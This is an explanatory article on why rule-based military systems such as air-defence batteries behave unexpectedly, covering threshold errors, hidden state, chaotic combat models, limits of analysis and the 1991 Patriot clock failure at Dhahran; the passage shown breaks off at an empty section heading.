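# Why rule-based military systems behave unexpectedly: software complexity, changing environments, enemy action and the limits of testing and training

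## What it means to predict a system that follows fixed rules

A rule-based military system is a weapon, sensor or control computer whose responses follow from instructions that people wrote in advance. Much of the software in air-defence batteries and flight controls works this way. Other systems get their behaviour from data. Engineers run thousands of examples through a neural network, and training adjusts its internal numbers, but nobody writes down the resulting rule. Although the rules in rule-based systems are written down, these systems have surprised their designers, crews and commanders, sometimes when the software followed its instructions exactly.

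Writers do not agree on what to call systems that follow fixed rules. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, Scharre (2016) observed that people tend to call a simple threshold device such as a toaster or a mine "automatic", a more complex rule-based system "automated", and a system that learns or adapts "autonomous". But some writers also call complex rule-based systems "autonomous", he noted, and no clear boundaries separate the categories. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), defines automated systems more strictly, as those governed by prescriptive rules that permit no deviation.

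US policy uses "autonomous" in another sense, for a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Whether people wrote a system's rules is separate from whether a person must approve each shot, so a weapon with fixed rules can be autonomous in this sense. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Harpy, an Israeli drone that, from the early 1990s, could find and attack radar transmitters and arguably met the definition.

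### Rules, state and determinism

A system is deterministic if the same starting state and the same inputs always give the same output. "State" here means everything the system holds in memory at one moment, including its clocks, its mode, the operator's settings and its records of the objects it is following. Two functions describe such a system:

next state = F(state, input)

action = G(state, input)

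In a rule-based system, people wrote F and G, and both stay the same until someone installs new software, while the state changes all the time. *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, draws a similar distinction. Under its definition, every autonomous weapon can change its own internal states. Some can also change their own transition rules, which amounts to rewriting F in the field, but a rule-based system does not do this.

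A rule-based system need not be deterministic, because a programmer can write a random choice into a rule. For example, a radar can pick its next frequency at random so that an enemy cannot know in advance which one to jam. Conversely, a neural network can be deterministic once its weights are fixed, even though nobody wrote its rules.

Predictability differs from both because it depends on who is predicting. It is how well a given person can say beforehand what the system will do in a given situation. Determinism guarantees only that someone who knew F, G, the complete state and every input, and had time to do the calculation, would get the right answer. Real people always lack at least one of these, and sometimes a tiny error in one is enough to make the prediction wrong.

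Blanchard and colleagues therefore treat predictability as a spectrum and expect no real system to sit at either end. They use "predictability problem" to mean that people can foresee a system's behaviour after deployment with only limited certainty. They also point out that this uncertainty has bounds, because hardware and software limit what a machine can do. A battery whose missiles reach 40 km cannot hit a target 100 km away, whatever its program computes.

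### From sensor reading to action

An example helps to show where the missing knowledge lies. The following air-defence rule is invented and belongs to no real system. The battery engages a track if the track:

- closes on the battery faster than 300 m/s,
- is descending,
- lies within 40 km, and
- gives no valid friendly reply within two seconds.

A track is the system's running record of one detected object's position, speed and presumed identity. The friendly reply comes from identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends a coded query to an aircraft and treats a valid reply as proof that the aircraft is friendly.

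Between the aircraft in the sky and the missile on the launcher lie several steps, each with its own inputs and outputs.

| Step | What enters | What leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor reading | Radar echoes | Range, direction and height of each echo, with a time |
| Track | New readings and the existing tracks | Position, speed and rate of climb or descent for each presumed object |
| Classification | The track and the result of the IFF query | A label such as "friendly" or "no valid reply" |
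| Rule | The labelled track, plus the system's mode and settings | "Engage" or "do not engage" |
| Action | The rule's output, the launcher's status and, in some modes, an operator's consent | A launch, a prompt on a screen, or nothing |

The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which sets American policy on such weapons, lists similar engagement functions: acquiring, tracking and identifying potential targets, prioritising them, deciding when to fire and guiding the weapon to the target.

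Suppose a jet approaches the invented battery. The radar sends out a pulse, and the echo comes back 267 microseconds later. At the speed of light, the pulse covers 80 km in that time, out and back, so the jet is 40 km away. In a simple radar, the echo doesn't show the jet's speed or identity. One second later, another echo gives a distance of 39.68 km, so the tracking software computes a closing speed of 320 m/s. To do this, it has to match the two echoes, assuming that both came from the same aircraft. If the match is wrong, so is the speed, and the software may even create a false track, a record of an object that doesn't exist.

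The IFF equipment now sends its query and waits two seconds for a valid reply, but none arrives. The jet covers another 640 m in that time. It may be hostile, its IFF equipment may have broken, it may carry last week's codes, or the query may never have reached it. The classification step gives all of these cases the same label.

The rule then makes four comparisons. The closing speed is above 300 m/s, the height is falling, the range is under 40 km, and there was no valid reply, so the output is "engage". Depending on the mode, the battery fires or the crew gets a prompt. At 320 m/s the jet needs 125 seconds to fly 40 km, so the crew has at most about two minutes, minus the missile's flight time.

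Each step loses some information about the aircraft. The final calculation uses only a few numbers and a label, and every comparison can be correct even when the track that supplied those values is wrong.

### Who is doing the predicting

Now suppose the jet is friendly and is hurrying home with broken IFF equipment. The battery is in automatic mode, and the missile launches. People would disagree about whether this was predictable.

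The designer knows the rule and could quickly work out that any fast, descending aircraft with failed IFF equipment satisfies it, but she cannot know how often such aircraft will fly towards a battery in a future war. A tester knows how the system behaved in the cases he ran, which include a friendly jet with failed IFF equipment only if somebody put one in the test plan. The operator has probably never read the code and has only seconds to decide, using her training and a symbol on a screen.

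The commander, by contrast, has to decide whether to leave the battery in automatic mode overnight and in which sector. He therefore needs to know what kinds of aircraft it might engage over many hours, since he will never hear about most of them individually.

The enemy also wants to predict the system and, unlike everyone else, can choose some of its inputs. An enemy pilot who notices that aircraft approaching at 290 m/s never draw fire can exploit that regularity without knowing the whole program. Scharre calls exploiting predictable behaviour in this way "behavioral hacking". An armed force wants its own people, but not the enemy, to be able to predict its equipment. Fixed rules make this hard because the enemy can find the same regularities that the crew relies on.

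For Scharre, operators have effective control over a system that runs without constant supervision if they can predict its behaviour, including the conditions under which it will fail, and can take corrective action when it does. When the crew has two minutes or less to respond, control depends heavily on prediction.

He does not ask operators to predict every act. People hand a task to a machine partly because they cannot list every situation in advance. The owner of a self-driving car, for example, does not know exactly when it will brake or turn, and has to trust it to do so acceptably. An operator most needs to know the limits within which the system will behave acceptably.

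### Consistency and foresight

In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a UNIDIR study of military AI, Holland Michel (2020) sums up the common demand that a system do what people expect of it, and for reasons they can understand. He also asks what level of predictability is appropriate in any given use. The word "expect" covers two questions, which apply to rule-based systems as much as to learned ones.

Predictability can mean how consistently a system performs its function, which engineers can measure with repeated trials and a success rate. It can also mean how well a particular person can foresee what the system will do in a real operation, with weather, other aircraft, tired crews and an opponent. A success rate alone is not enough to judge this, because it describes performance under the conditions of the trials.

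How consistently a system performs and how well people can foresee its behavior are separate questions, so a good answer to the first should not be taken as an answer to the second. If the invented battery follows its rule correctly in 1,000 test runs out of 1,000, it is highly consistent, but it will engage the friendly jet with the broken IFF equipment just as consistently. An old gun that jams about once in fifty rounds is less consistent, but a crew that has used it for a long time knows the rate and plans around it.

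### Scharre's list of causes

Scharre argued that rule-based systems, like learning systems, can act in unexpected ways if they are complex enough, and he gave five reasons.

He began with malfunctions and bugs, which become more likely as a system gains parts and lines of code. He cited industry averages of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines, which rigorous testing has in some cases reduced to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter, by his count, has over 20 million lines. A program of that size would still have 2,000 errors at the lowest rate and 10,000 at the 0.5 rate. The averages come from a 2004 programming handbook and do not separate harmless errors from dangerous ones, so they show only the scale of the problem.

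His next cause is what he calls system failure, where no single part breaks down but the parts interact in ways that nobody anticipated and cause trouble. In the invented case, two batteries that share data might each track the same jet correctly, and the software that merges their data might produce two tracks.

Systems also become more opaque as they gain functions, and even trained users lose track of what the machine is doing. Scharre's example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disengaged, which he describes as a rare but minor fault. The aircraft had been flying normally, but the pilots misread the situation and stalled it. Scharre puts only part of the blame on poor interfaces and opaque automation, which seems right because the pilots also made a series of errors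 while flying by hand.

The fourth cause is unanticipated interactions with the environment. The onboard computers of eight F-22 fighters failed as the aircraft crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Tests had not revealed what the software would do there. Scharre's source is a retired general's remarks on television, so the case is better evidence that such a failure happened than of how it happened. The last cause is the adversary, who may break into the software, feed it false signals, or exploit its predictable behavior, as the pilot flying at 290 m/s does.

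After the list, Scharre cautioned that complex autonomous systems may behave predictably and safely under most operating conditions, and that calling them "unpredictable" is a common misunderstanding. The difficulty is that nobody can confidently verify their behaviour under all conditions, so operators are unsure where the points of failure lie and cannot avoid them. On this view, a long record of good service provides real evidence about how a system behaves in ordinary conditions, but almost none about how it would behave in a condition that has never come up.

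### What counts as a failure

If the invented battery shoots down the friendly jet, the Department of Defense could count that as a failure even though the software followed its rule. Its definition of failure covers the "inability of the system to perform as intended or designed", and the causes it lists include "software coding errors", jamming, spoofing, decoys and other enemy countermeasures, and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". The last cause matters most here because it includes cases where all the code worked. The department adds that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level, since a weapon that never engaged anything would avoid them but be useless.

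The same glossary defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against persons or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, including unacceptable levels of collateral damage. The 2012 version, which Scharre quoted, had the phrase "resulting in damage" after "force". On a plain reading, a missile that narrowly misses a friendly jet falls under the 2023 wording but might not have fallen under the earlier one. The wording may change again, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. In July 2026, Just Security described that update as still pending.

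UNIDIR adopted the 2012 American definition of failure and noted that a failed system may keep running, but in a very different way. It used "accident" only for failures that harm unintended people or cause harm at an unintended time or place. The death of the friendly jet's pilot would be an accident in that sense and an unintended engagement under the American definition. A battery that doesn't fire at an enemy missile passing overhead has also failed, even though it has engaged nobody.

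## Why fixed rules can still give unpredictable results

Users may be unable to predict what a program will do even if it contains no mistakes. Measurements are slightly wrong, much of what the program holds in memory is hidden from users, small differences can grow as rules repeat, and some questions about programs take too long to answer. A system can have any one of these problems without the others.

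### Small errors near a threshold

Many calculations pass an error on at about its original size, but a threshold can turn a small error into the opposite action. If a radar overestimates a jet's closing speed by 2 m/s, the number on the display is 2 m/s too high, which usually doesn't matter. Under the invented air-defence rule, which requires a closing speed above 300 m/s, the same error can turn a true speed of 299 into a reading of 301 and lead to a launch that the rule should have prevented.

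Suppose a jet closes at 298 m/s and meets the other three conditions. The speed readings have a bell-shaped random error with a standard deviation of 5 m/s, so about two-thirds of them fall within 5 m/s of the truth. A reading exceeds 300 if its error is more than 2 m/s upwards, which is 0.4 standard deviations:

P(one reading above 300) = P(Z > 0.4) ≈ 0.34

If one such reading is enough to trigger the rule, and the radar takes ten readings with independent errors, then:

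P(at least one of ten above 300) = 1 − (1 − 0.3446)^10 ≈ 0.985

On paper, the rule spares every jet slower than 300 m/s. In practice, it fires at this one about 98.5 per cent of the time. The result depends heavily on how the designer uses the readings:

| True closing speed | Chance of firing on one reading | Chance if any of ten readings suffices | Chance if the rule uses the average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
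| 290 m/s | 2% | 21% | under 0.1% |
| 295 m/s | 16% | 82% | under 0.1% |
| 298 m/s | 34% | 98.5% | 10% |
| 302 m/s | 66% | over 99.9% | 90% |

Averaging ten readings cuts the standard deviation from 5 m/s to about 1.6 m/s. But at one reading per second, this takes about ten seconds, during which the jet covers roughly 3 km, and a jet at 302 m/s still escapes one time in ten. Raising the threshold to 310 m/s would better protect the jet at 298 m/s, but the results would then be uncertain for speeds around 310 m/s. The designer can narrow or move this band of uncertainty, but can't eliminate it while the sensor has any error.

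The figures for ten readings also depend on the errors being independent. If a single fault shifted all ten readings by the same amount, the extra readings would add no new chances to cross the line, and the probability would stay at 34 per cent. Therefore, a designer who knows only the size of a typical error cannot work out how often the rule will misfire.

Probabilities can describe a rule that always gives the same output for the same reading, because the reading itself may be uncertain. Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024), in *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*, defend this use of probability with the example of a robot hand tossing a die. Physics determines which face lands upwards, and someone who recorded the release precisely could calculate it. Anyone who knows just the range of possible releases can only give odds. The battery's comparison with 300 is equally fixed,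 but nobody knows the next sensor error, so people can only give odds on the result.

### What the observer cannot see

Ladkin and colleagues call software "nominally deterministic" if each action has an exactly defined effect on memory and changes nothing else. For example, an instruction to add 1 to x changes x from 7 to 8 and leaves every other variable alone.

A program's text does not always determine what the program does. The standard for C, a common programming language, leaves the meaning of some statements to the compiler, the software that translates a program into machine instructions. The same program can therefore behave differently when a different compiler translates it. Programmers who need high reliability often use only the parts of the language that the standard fully defines.

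Running the program on real equipment adds further conditions. Ladkin and colleagues give a partial list of what nominal determinism requires:

- The hardware has no intermittent faults.
- The system keeps no stored data, such as a database.
- No result depends on which of two parallel tasks gets there first, a problem known as a race condition.
- Connected systems are also deterministic and keep no state, which rules out clocks.
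- External signals do not interrupt at arbitrary moments, which rules out live communications.

An air-defence battery breaks most of these conditions by design, because it stores tracks, reads a clock, runs tasks in parallel and receives messages from other radars. An observer who repeats only the inputs he can see may get a different result because the rest of the system's state has changed, not because the battery behaves randomly.

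During the two-second wait for a friendly reply, a valid reply might arrive after 1.999 seconds while the processor is busy with messages from another radar until 2.003 seconds. By then two tasks are waiting, one to record the reply and the other to close the window. The track gets the label "friendly" if the recording task runs first, but if the closing task does, the label is "no valid reply" and the battery may fire. The order could depend on how much other work the processor has, and therefore on how many other aircraft are in the sky.

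Whether this counts as a software error depends on whether the specification said which task should go first. If it didn't, either order complies. A designer who anticipated this case could have the software compare the reply's arrival time with the limit, so that the order of the tasks wouldn't matter. The crew sees only the label, and investigators who later replay the radar recording on a lightly loaded system may see the jet correctly labelled "friendly".

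Ladkin and colleagues add that people can rarely be certain that nothing in a system or its surroundings has changed since the last run. They advise assuming that something has changed and that nobody will know what. This advice is sensible for a networked battery, whose connected equipment and software versions change over its life, but it matters less for a sealed device with one sensor and a few bytes of memory.

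### Small differences that grow

Hidden differences matter more when a program uses each result as the starting point for its next calculation. A standard example is the formula

x(n+1) = 4x(n)(1 − x(n))

In *Reducing Non-Monotonicities in Combat Models*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Vinyard (2001) ran this formula from two starting values, 0.7 and a number about 2.2 × 10^−16 larger. The two sequences visibly diverged between the 40th and 50th steps. On average the gap doubles at each step, and fifty doublings multiply it by about 10^15. Mathematicians call systems this sensitive to their starting values chaotic.

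Ladkin and colleagues describe a program with a similar loop, which repeats a formula a very large number of times and then sets y to 1 if x is below 0.5 and to 0 otherwise. Every step is deterministic, yet predicting y in advance is practically impossible, because starting values that differ by too little to measure can end up on opposite sides of the 0.5 threshold.

#### The RAND combat model

Something similar can happen with simple military rules. Dewar, Gillogly and Juncosa (1991), in *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, examined a simulated battle between two forces, Blue and Red. The model used no random numbers. At each step it calculated losses as follows:

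B(n+1) = B(n) − R(n)/2048

R(n+1) = R(n) − B(n)/512

B and R are the numbers of Blue and Red troops still fighting. Each Blue soldier inflicts four times as many losses per step as each Red soldier, which could represent a small, entrenched force facing a large attacking one.

With these two equations alone, the winner is easy to predict. Squaring them and subtracting shows that the quantity R² − 4B² shrinks by about one part in a million at each step but never changes sign. Red therefore wins if it starts with more than twice as many troops as Blue, and extra troops never hurt the side that gets them. *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields* (2026) shows that in the classical continuous version, the Lanchester model, a similar quantity stays exactly constant and its sign decides which army survives.

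Dewar and colleagues added rules for calling reinforcements and for withdrawing. The values below come from Vinyard's description of the model:

| Decision | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Call reinforcements | R/B is 4 or more, or Blue is below 80% of its initial strength | R/B is 2.5 or less, or Red is below 80% of its initial strength |
| Size and delay | Up to 5 blocks of 300 troops, each arriving after 70 steps | The same |
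| Withdraw | R/B is 10 or more, or Blue is below 70% of its initial strength | R/B is 1.5 or less, or Red is below 70% of its initial strength |

Under these rules, adding troops to one side could make that side do worse. Vinyard rebuilt the model and ran it for 69,451 combinations of starting strengths. When Blue began with 900 troops, Red began to win at about 2,800 and won with every larger force. When Blue began with 450, the winner switched back and forth many times as Red's starting strength rose from 700 to 1,800.

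The opening of a single battle shows how extra troops can hurt a side. Suppose that each call for reinforcements brings one block of 300 troops, and that Blue starts with 450 troops and Red with 1,120. The Red-to-Blue ratio is 2.49, just under Red's limit of 2.5, so Red calls for reinforcements at once. Over the next 70 steps Red loses 59 troops and then receives 300, which leaves it with 1,361. If Red starts with 1,130 troops instead, the ratio is 2.51, so Red makes no call, and the ratio then rises further above the limit. After 70 steps Red has 1,071 troops, 290 fewer than in the first case.

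The difference changes when Blue crosses its own reinforcement threshold and therefore when its extra troops arrive, which affects Red's next decision. Palmore (1997) attributed instability in combat models partly to such timing problems, which arise when a simulation crosses thresholds, and partly to computer arithmetic.

*Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models* (1997), the study's later journal version, explains that few modellers claim to predict the outcome of a real battle, but many claim that their models can show which of two options is better. The reversals undermine this second claim, which requires a model in which more combat power never leads to a worse result.

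#### Bad rules or a general problem?

Some critics blamed the particular rules in the RAND model. Vinyard reports that one of them, Cooper, eliminated the reversals in 1994 by counting reserves as well as engaged troops in the withdrawal decision. This might help because a side that counts only engaged troops can withdraw just before its reinforcements arrive. For example, if Blue starts with 450 troops and Red with 700, Red calls for reinforcements immediately, but the ratio falls below 1.5 at step 69 and Red withdraws one step before its 300 reinforcements arrive. If Red starts with 710, it is still fighting when they arrive.

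Cooper's result shows that better rules can remove some reversals, but he varied only two of the model's 18 parameters. Vinyard and Lucas searched the original model much more widely in a 2002 article in *Phalanx*, the bulletin of the Military Operations Research Society (MORS). They varied each of nine pairs of matching Blue and Red parameters, such as initial strengths or reinforcement delays, under 16 settings of the other parameters. This produced 144 maps of who won, from about ten million simulated battles.

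Reversals appeared in 78 of the 144 maps (54 per cent), including every map that varied initial strengths or reinforcement delays and 94 per cent of those that varied the rates at which each side inflicted losses. None appeared in the maps that varied either pair of withdrawal thresholds. The original finding was therefore not limited to one pair of parameters. However, Vinyard and Lucas deliberately kept the other settings close to the original values, so the 54 per cent does not describe combat models in general.

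Larger models can have the same problem. Vinyard reports that Saeger and colleagues found reversals in Vector-in-Command, a US Army combat model, and then established that the code and data were correct. Speight (2003) reviewed the evidence and concluded that the problem arises mainly from how models represent military decisions and the allocation of resources. He suggested that many of these features also occur in historical battles. But he called most knowledge of the subject "unsystematic and anecdotal", so it does not show how common the problem is.

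#### Does randomness remove it?

Real battles involve chance, so several analysts proposed adding random variation to the models and averaging many runs. Lucas (1997), in *A Study of Non-Monotonicity and Randomness in Combat Models*, found that both the amount of randomness and where a modeller puts it can substantially affect the results. In Vinyard's experiments, which needed about 4.5 billion simulated battles, randomising the loss rates reduced his measure of reversals by an average factor of about 10,000, but some other choices increased it by a factor of about 100.

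It is hard to tell how much randomness produced the improvement. Vinyard describes the standard deviation of each loss rate as a tenth of the square root of its mean. For Red, whose rate is 1/2048, the standard deviation would be more than four times the rate if he applied the formula to the rate, but only about 0.2 per cent of the divisor if he applied it to the divisor, 2048. The result therefore gives little guidance on how much randomness another model would need.

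Analysts also disagreed about whether randomness makes a model less prone to reversals. In a joint article in the MORS bulletin *Phalanx* (Allen and Lucas, 1997), Allen argued that randomness had made reversals smaller but not clearly fewer. Lucas replied that size matters too, because a 44.7 per cent chance of winning is for practical purposes the same as 45.3 per cent. He also warned that the benefit appeared only after hundreds of runs, and that ten or twenty runs per case often produced more reversals than the model without randomness. They agreed that most studies could not do hundreds of runs per case.

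Speight later built an experimental model to compare ways of adding randomness, and offered provisional guidance on which parameters to vary and by how much. Even with a good average, though, a commander could not be sure how a particular battle would end, because the average describes the odds over many simulated battles and a small difference may still decide the one the commander fights.

#### From a simulated battle to a weapon

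The RAND model represents whole forces with a few numbers and does not control a weapon. Vinyard repeats Dewar and colleagues' warning that chaos in a combat model may or may not reflect chaos on the battlefield. Still, the model proves that a short list of deterministic rules, with no coding error or random input, can produce results that contradict the very reasonable expectation that more troops are at least as good as fewer.

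Fixed rules can give unpredictable results when a system combines thresholds, delays and actions that change the inputs to later decisions. Some weapon systems have all three. For example, when a battery launches a missile, it has one fewer left and its launcher may be busy for several seconds, which can affect which target it engages next. A slight change in when the first jet appears could then alter the order of several later shots.

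But repetition doesn't always make differences grow. A missile's guidance system also repeats its rules many times a second, and engineers design it to reduce heading errors. A system that applies a rule once to each target and keeps no record has no loop in which an early difference could grow. Engineers therefore have to examine the particular weapon, and they can't use the combat model's percentages to estimate how often it will misbehave.

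The combat studies suggest where to look for unpredictable results. Allen and Lucas observed that reversals tend to appear when an engagement is "in the balance", and not when one side has an overwhelming advantage. Five tanks will almost certainly lose whether they face 80, 100 or 120. A designer could similarly concentrate on cases that are close to a threshold or in which two events happen at nearly the same time.

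### The limits of prediction by analysis

By examining the four comparisons in the invented rule, an analyst can easily work out whether it will ever output "engage" for a track labelled "friendly". But no general method can answer such questions for every program.

Henry Gordon Rice, an American mathematician, published the proof of Rice's theorem in 1953. The theorem concerns any property of what programs do, rather than how their code is written, that some programs have and others lack. It shows that no single procedure can correctly determine, in a finite time and for every possible program, whether the program has that property.

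No checker can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever output "engage". For any program P, we can write a new program that runs P silently, then outputs "engage". The new program will output "engage" if P finishes, and never will if P runs forever. A checker that worked on every program could therefore be used to determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs.

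Rice's theorem still allows an analyst to prove things about a particular program. It also assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A computer with finite memory has a finite number of states, so if it is deterministic and receives no new inputs, it must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself. With inputs, the analyst would have to follow more paths, but their states would still come from a finite set, so the question is decidable in principle.

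The practical obstacle is the number of possible states. One kilobyte of memory, 1,024 bytes, contains 8,192 bits, each of which can be 0 or 1, so it has 2^8192 possible states, or about 10^2466. A computer that checked 10^18 states a second would check only about 3 × 10^35 in ten billion years. Each additional bit doubles the total. The number of combinations of settings in a complex system grows in the same way, which makes it impossible to test them all.

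A program may reach only a small fraction of these states, and analysts can often treat many of them as one. In the invented rule, for example, every state with a recorded closing speed of 300 m/s or less leads to "do not engage", whatever else is in memory, so one short argument covers them all. Grouping states this way works well when the result depends on a few current values, but is harder when it depends on a long history, as it does for the reinforcements in the RAND model.

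Some programs may have no practical shortcut for predicting their output. Ladkin and colleagues give the example of a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic program whose output looks random. Its designers intend predicting the next number to take far longer than running the program, or to need more computing power than anyone has. A weapon's control software is not normally designed to be hard to predict, but it can still be easy to analyse in one respect and hard in another. An analyst might prove that a battery never launches at a track with a recorded range above 40 km, yet have no quicker way than a full simulation to find out which of two approaching jets it will engage first.

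## How errors and interactions arise in complex software

A program can misbehave because a programmer made a mistake, because its specification was wrong, or because two parts that each work as specified cause problems when they interact. The invented air-defence rule can illustrate all three.

Suppose the specification requires a closing speed above 300 m/s and a programmer types 30. Almost every approaching aircraft meets the condition. This is a coding error, because the program departs from its specification, and a careful reader can find it by comparing the two.

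Now suppose the programmer types everything correctly, including the two-second wait for a friendly reply. The people who chose two seconds had watched exercises with only a few aircraft. In a crowded sky, many IFF sets transmit at once, and a valid reply can take three seconds to arrive. The battery will then mislabel friendly aircraft, even though the program matches its specification. The requirement is wrong, and only someone who compares it with conditions in the field will notice.

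Suppose, as an example of a harmful interaction, that the tracking software deletes a track after four seconds without an echo and gives the aircraft a new track number when it reappears. The IFF software files each reply under the track number. To limit transmissions that an enemy could detect, it also waits 30 seconds before sending another query in the same direction. Both programs pass their own tests. Then a friendly jet that has already replied flies behind a hill for five seconds and reappears with a new track number. The IFF software has no reply on file under that number and is still waiting to send another query, so two seconds later the rule's output is "engage".

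Each team's requirements were sensible on their own, but nobody wrote down that a reply must follow the aircraft to its new number. This is arguably a gap in the requirements, and it appears only when someone runs the two programs together in a scenario that includes a hill.

### What error counts can tell

The defect rates that Scharre cites are most useful for estimating coding errors. At the industry average, a program the size of the F-35's would contain 300,000 to 1,000,000 errors. Rigorous testing would reduce that to 2,000 to 10,000.

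Scharre mentions one exception. He writes that NASA reduced the number of errors in the space shuttle's software to zero through very labour-intensive work by teams of engineers. The software had about 500,000 lines, so even the lowest rate he cites, 0.1 errors per 1,000 lines, would have left 50 errors. "Zero" can only mean zero known errors, since nobody can count undiscovered ones. Scharre considers the same process unfeasible for programs with millions of lines, and the F-35's software is 40 times as long as the shuttle's.

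Lines of code are a poor measure of risk, though. Counting errors per line gives a misspelt label on a maintenance screen the same weight as a reversed comparison in the firing rule. It also ignores how often each line runs. Testers will find an error in the first hour if it takes effect every second, but one that needs a rare combination of events may go unnoticed for years. Rewriting a correct routine in half as many lines raises the program's errors per line without changing its behaviour. Adding code that checks for impossible values makes a program longer but probably safer.

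Wrong requirements may not show up in the error count, because every line of code does what the requirements specify. The number of possible interactions also grows faster than the program. A program with 2,000 modules has about 2 million pairs of modules that could in principle affect each other, and doubling it to 4,000 modules gives about 8 million pairs. Most pairs never exchange anything, but engineers have to confirm this, and some problems arise only among three or more modules.

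The rates also date from 2004, and programming tools have changed a lot since then. The Pentagon's latest test report on the F-35 counts the deficiencies testers noticed and the extra software versions developers had to produce, but these counts can't be converted into errors per 1,000 lines. The old rates still support the conclusion that a program of this size will enter service with errors.

### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

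On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. Alpha Battery, a Patriot air-defence unit assigned to protect the nearby air base, did not fire at it. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), attributes the failure to a calculation in the battery's control computer that became less accurate the longer the computer ran.

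The Army originally designed the Patriot for use in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 mph (670 m/s). It expected crews to move often and run the system for only a few hours at each site. In the Gulf, the batteries stayed in fixed positions and faced Scuds, which fly at about 3,750 mph (1,676 m/s). The Patriot's computers used a 1970s design with limited numerical precision.

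#### From the clock to the missed Scud

When the radar first detects something that resembles a Scud, the computer predicts where the object will be at the next look. It then places a "range gate" there, a region of the sky outside which it ignores all echoes. If the object turns up inside the gate, the computer treats it as a confirmed Scud and keeps tracking it. In simplified form, the prediction is:

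next position = last position + velocity × time since last detection

The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, so after 100 hours the count stood at 3,600,000. To get seconds, the program multiplied the count by 0.1. But a binary computer can't store 0.1 exactly, because in binary its digits repeat forever (0.000110011001100...), as the digits of one third do in decimal. The computer's registers, which hold the numbers used in a calculation, had only 24 bits, so the program had to cut the number off.

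The computer scientist Robert Skeel worked out which cut-off value would reproduce GAO's figures. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, a one-page article from July 1992, gives it as 0.1 × (1 − 2^−20), which is too small by about one part in a million. The error therefore grows with every tick of the clock:

error per tick = 0.1 × 2^−20 ≈ 9.537 × 10^−8 seconds

error after 100 hours = 3,600,000 × 9.537 × 10^−8 ≈ 0.3433 seconds

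A target moving at more than a kilometre and a half per second travels more than half a kilometre in a third of a second. Israeli crews had found from data recorded on their own Patriots that the gate shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours of running. Officials at the Patriot Project Office, which maintained the software, told GAO that the system would not track a Scud once the shift reached 50 per cent. Since the shift is proportional to running time, that happens after about 20 hours.

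| Hours of running | Clock error | Shift of the gate according to GAO | Shift at 3,750 mph | Shift as a percentage, scaled from the Israeli data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 s | 7 m | 6 m | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 s | 55 m | 46 m | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 s | 137 m | 115 m | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 s | 330 m | 276 m | 120% |
| 100 | 0.3433 s | 687 m | 576 m | 250% |

GAO's distances don't match the speed it gives for the Scud. At 3,750 mph, a missile travels 576 m in 0.3433 seconds, not 687 m. Dividing each of GAO's distances by the clock error gives about 2,000 m/s, or roughly 4,470 mph, so whoever prepared the table probably used 2,000 m/s. GAO does not explain the difference. It doesn't affect the conclusion, because the percentages come from the Israeli measurement and don't depend on the speed. After 100 hours the shift was about five times the limit, and the computer was discarding the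 echoes from the part of the sky where the Scud was.

This is also a simple example of hidden state. Two Patriots running the same program and facing the same Scud would behave differently if one had been running for an hour and the other for four days. Nothing in GAO's account suggests that the crew's display gave any sign of this.

#### A repair that reached only part of the program

Skeel noticed a problem with this explanation. To track a missile, the computer calculates the time between two radar pulses by subtracting one clock time from another. If both times are too small by one part in a million, so is the difference between them. For pulses one second apart, that's an error of a millionth of a second, in which a Scud moves less than 2 mm, so the error wouldn't have caused trouble even if the battery had run for a year.

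According to Skeel, the answer lay in the changes that programmers had made to adapt the Patriot to fast ballistic missiles. One change added a subroutine, a reusable piece of program, that converted clock time more accurately. The program needed it in about half a dozen places, but the programmers didn't insert it in all of them. The computer therefore sometimes subtracted an old, slightly short time from a new, accurate one. If t1 is the true time of the earlier pulse and t2 that of the later one, then:

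both times converted the old way: (t2 − t1) × (1 − 2^−20)

earlier time old, later time new: t2 − t1 × (1 − 2^−20) = (t2 − t1) + 2^−20 × t1

In the first line, the error depends on the gap between the pulses. In the second, it depends on how long the system has been running, and after 100 hours it is 0.3433 seconds. The computer overestimated the elapsed time, so it placed the gate too far along the Scud's path.

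If Skeel is right, this error would not have stopped either the old program or a fully updated one from tracking the Scud, because the two conversions did harm only when used together. Leaving out some of the calls was presumably a coding error, but a reviewer could have read every line of both routines without finding anything dangerous. A count of faulty lines would also miss the error, because it consisted of missing calls.

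Skeel's account is weakened by its sourcing, since he attributes it only to "further inquiries" and names no source. GAO's staff examined the Patriot's programs and some of its machine instructions, and their report doesn't mention a partial update. But Skeel's mechanism explains why the errors in the two times failed to cancel, which the report doesn't, and it gives exactly the right number. His account is probably correct, but confirming it would require examining the program itself.

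#### Was it outside the requirements?

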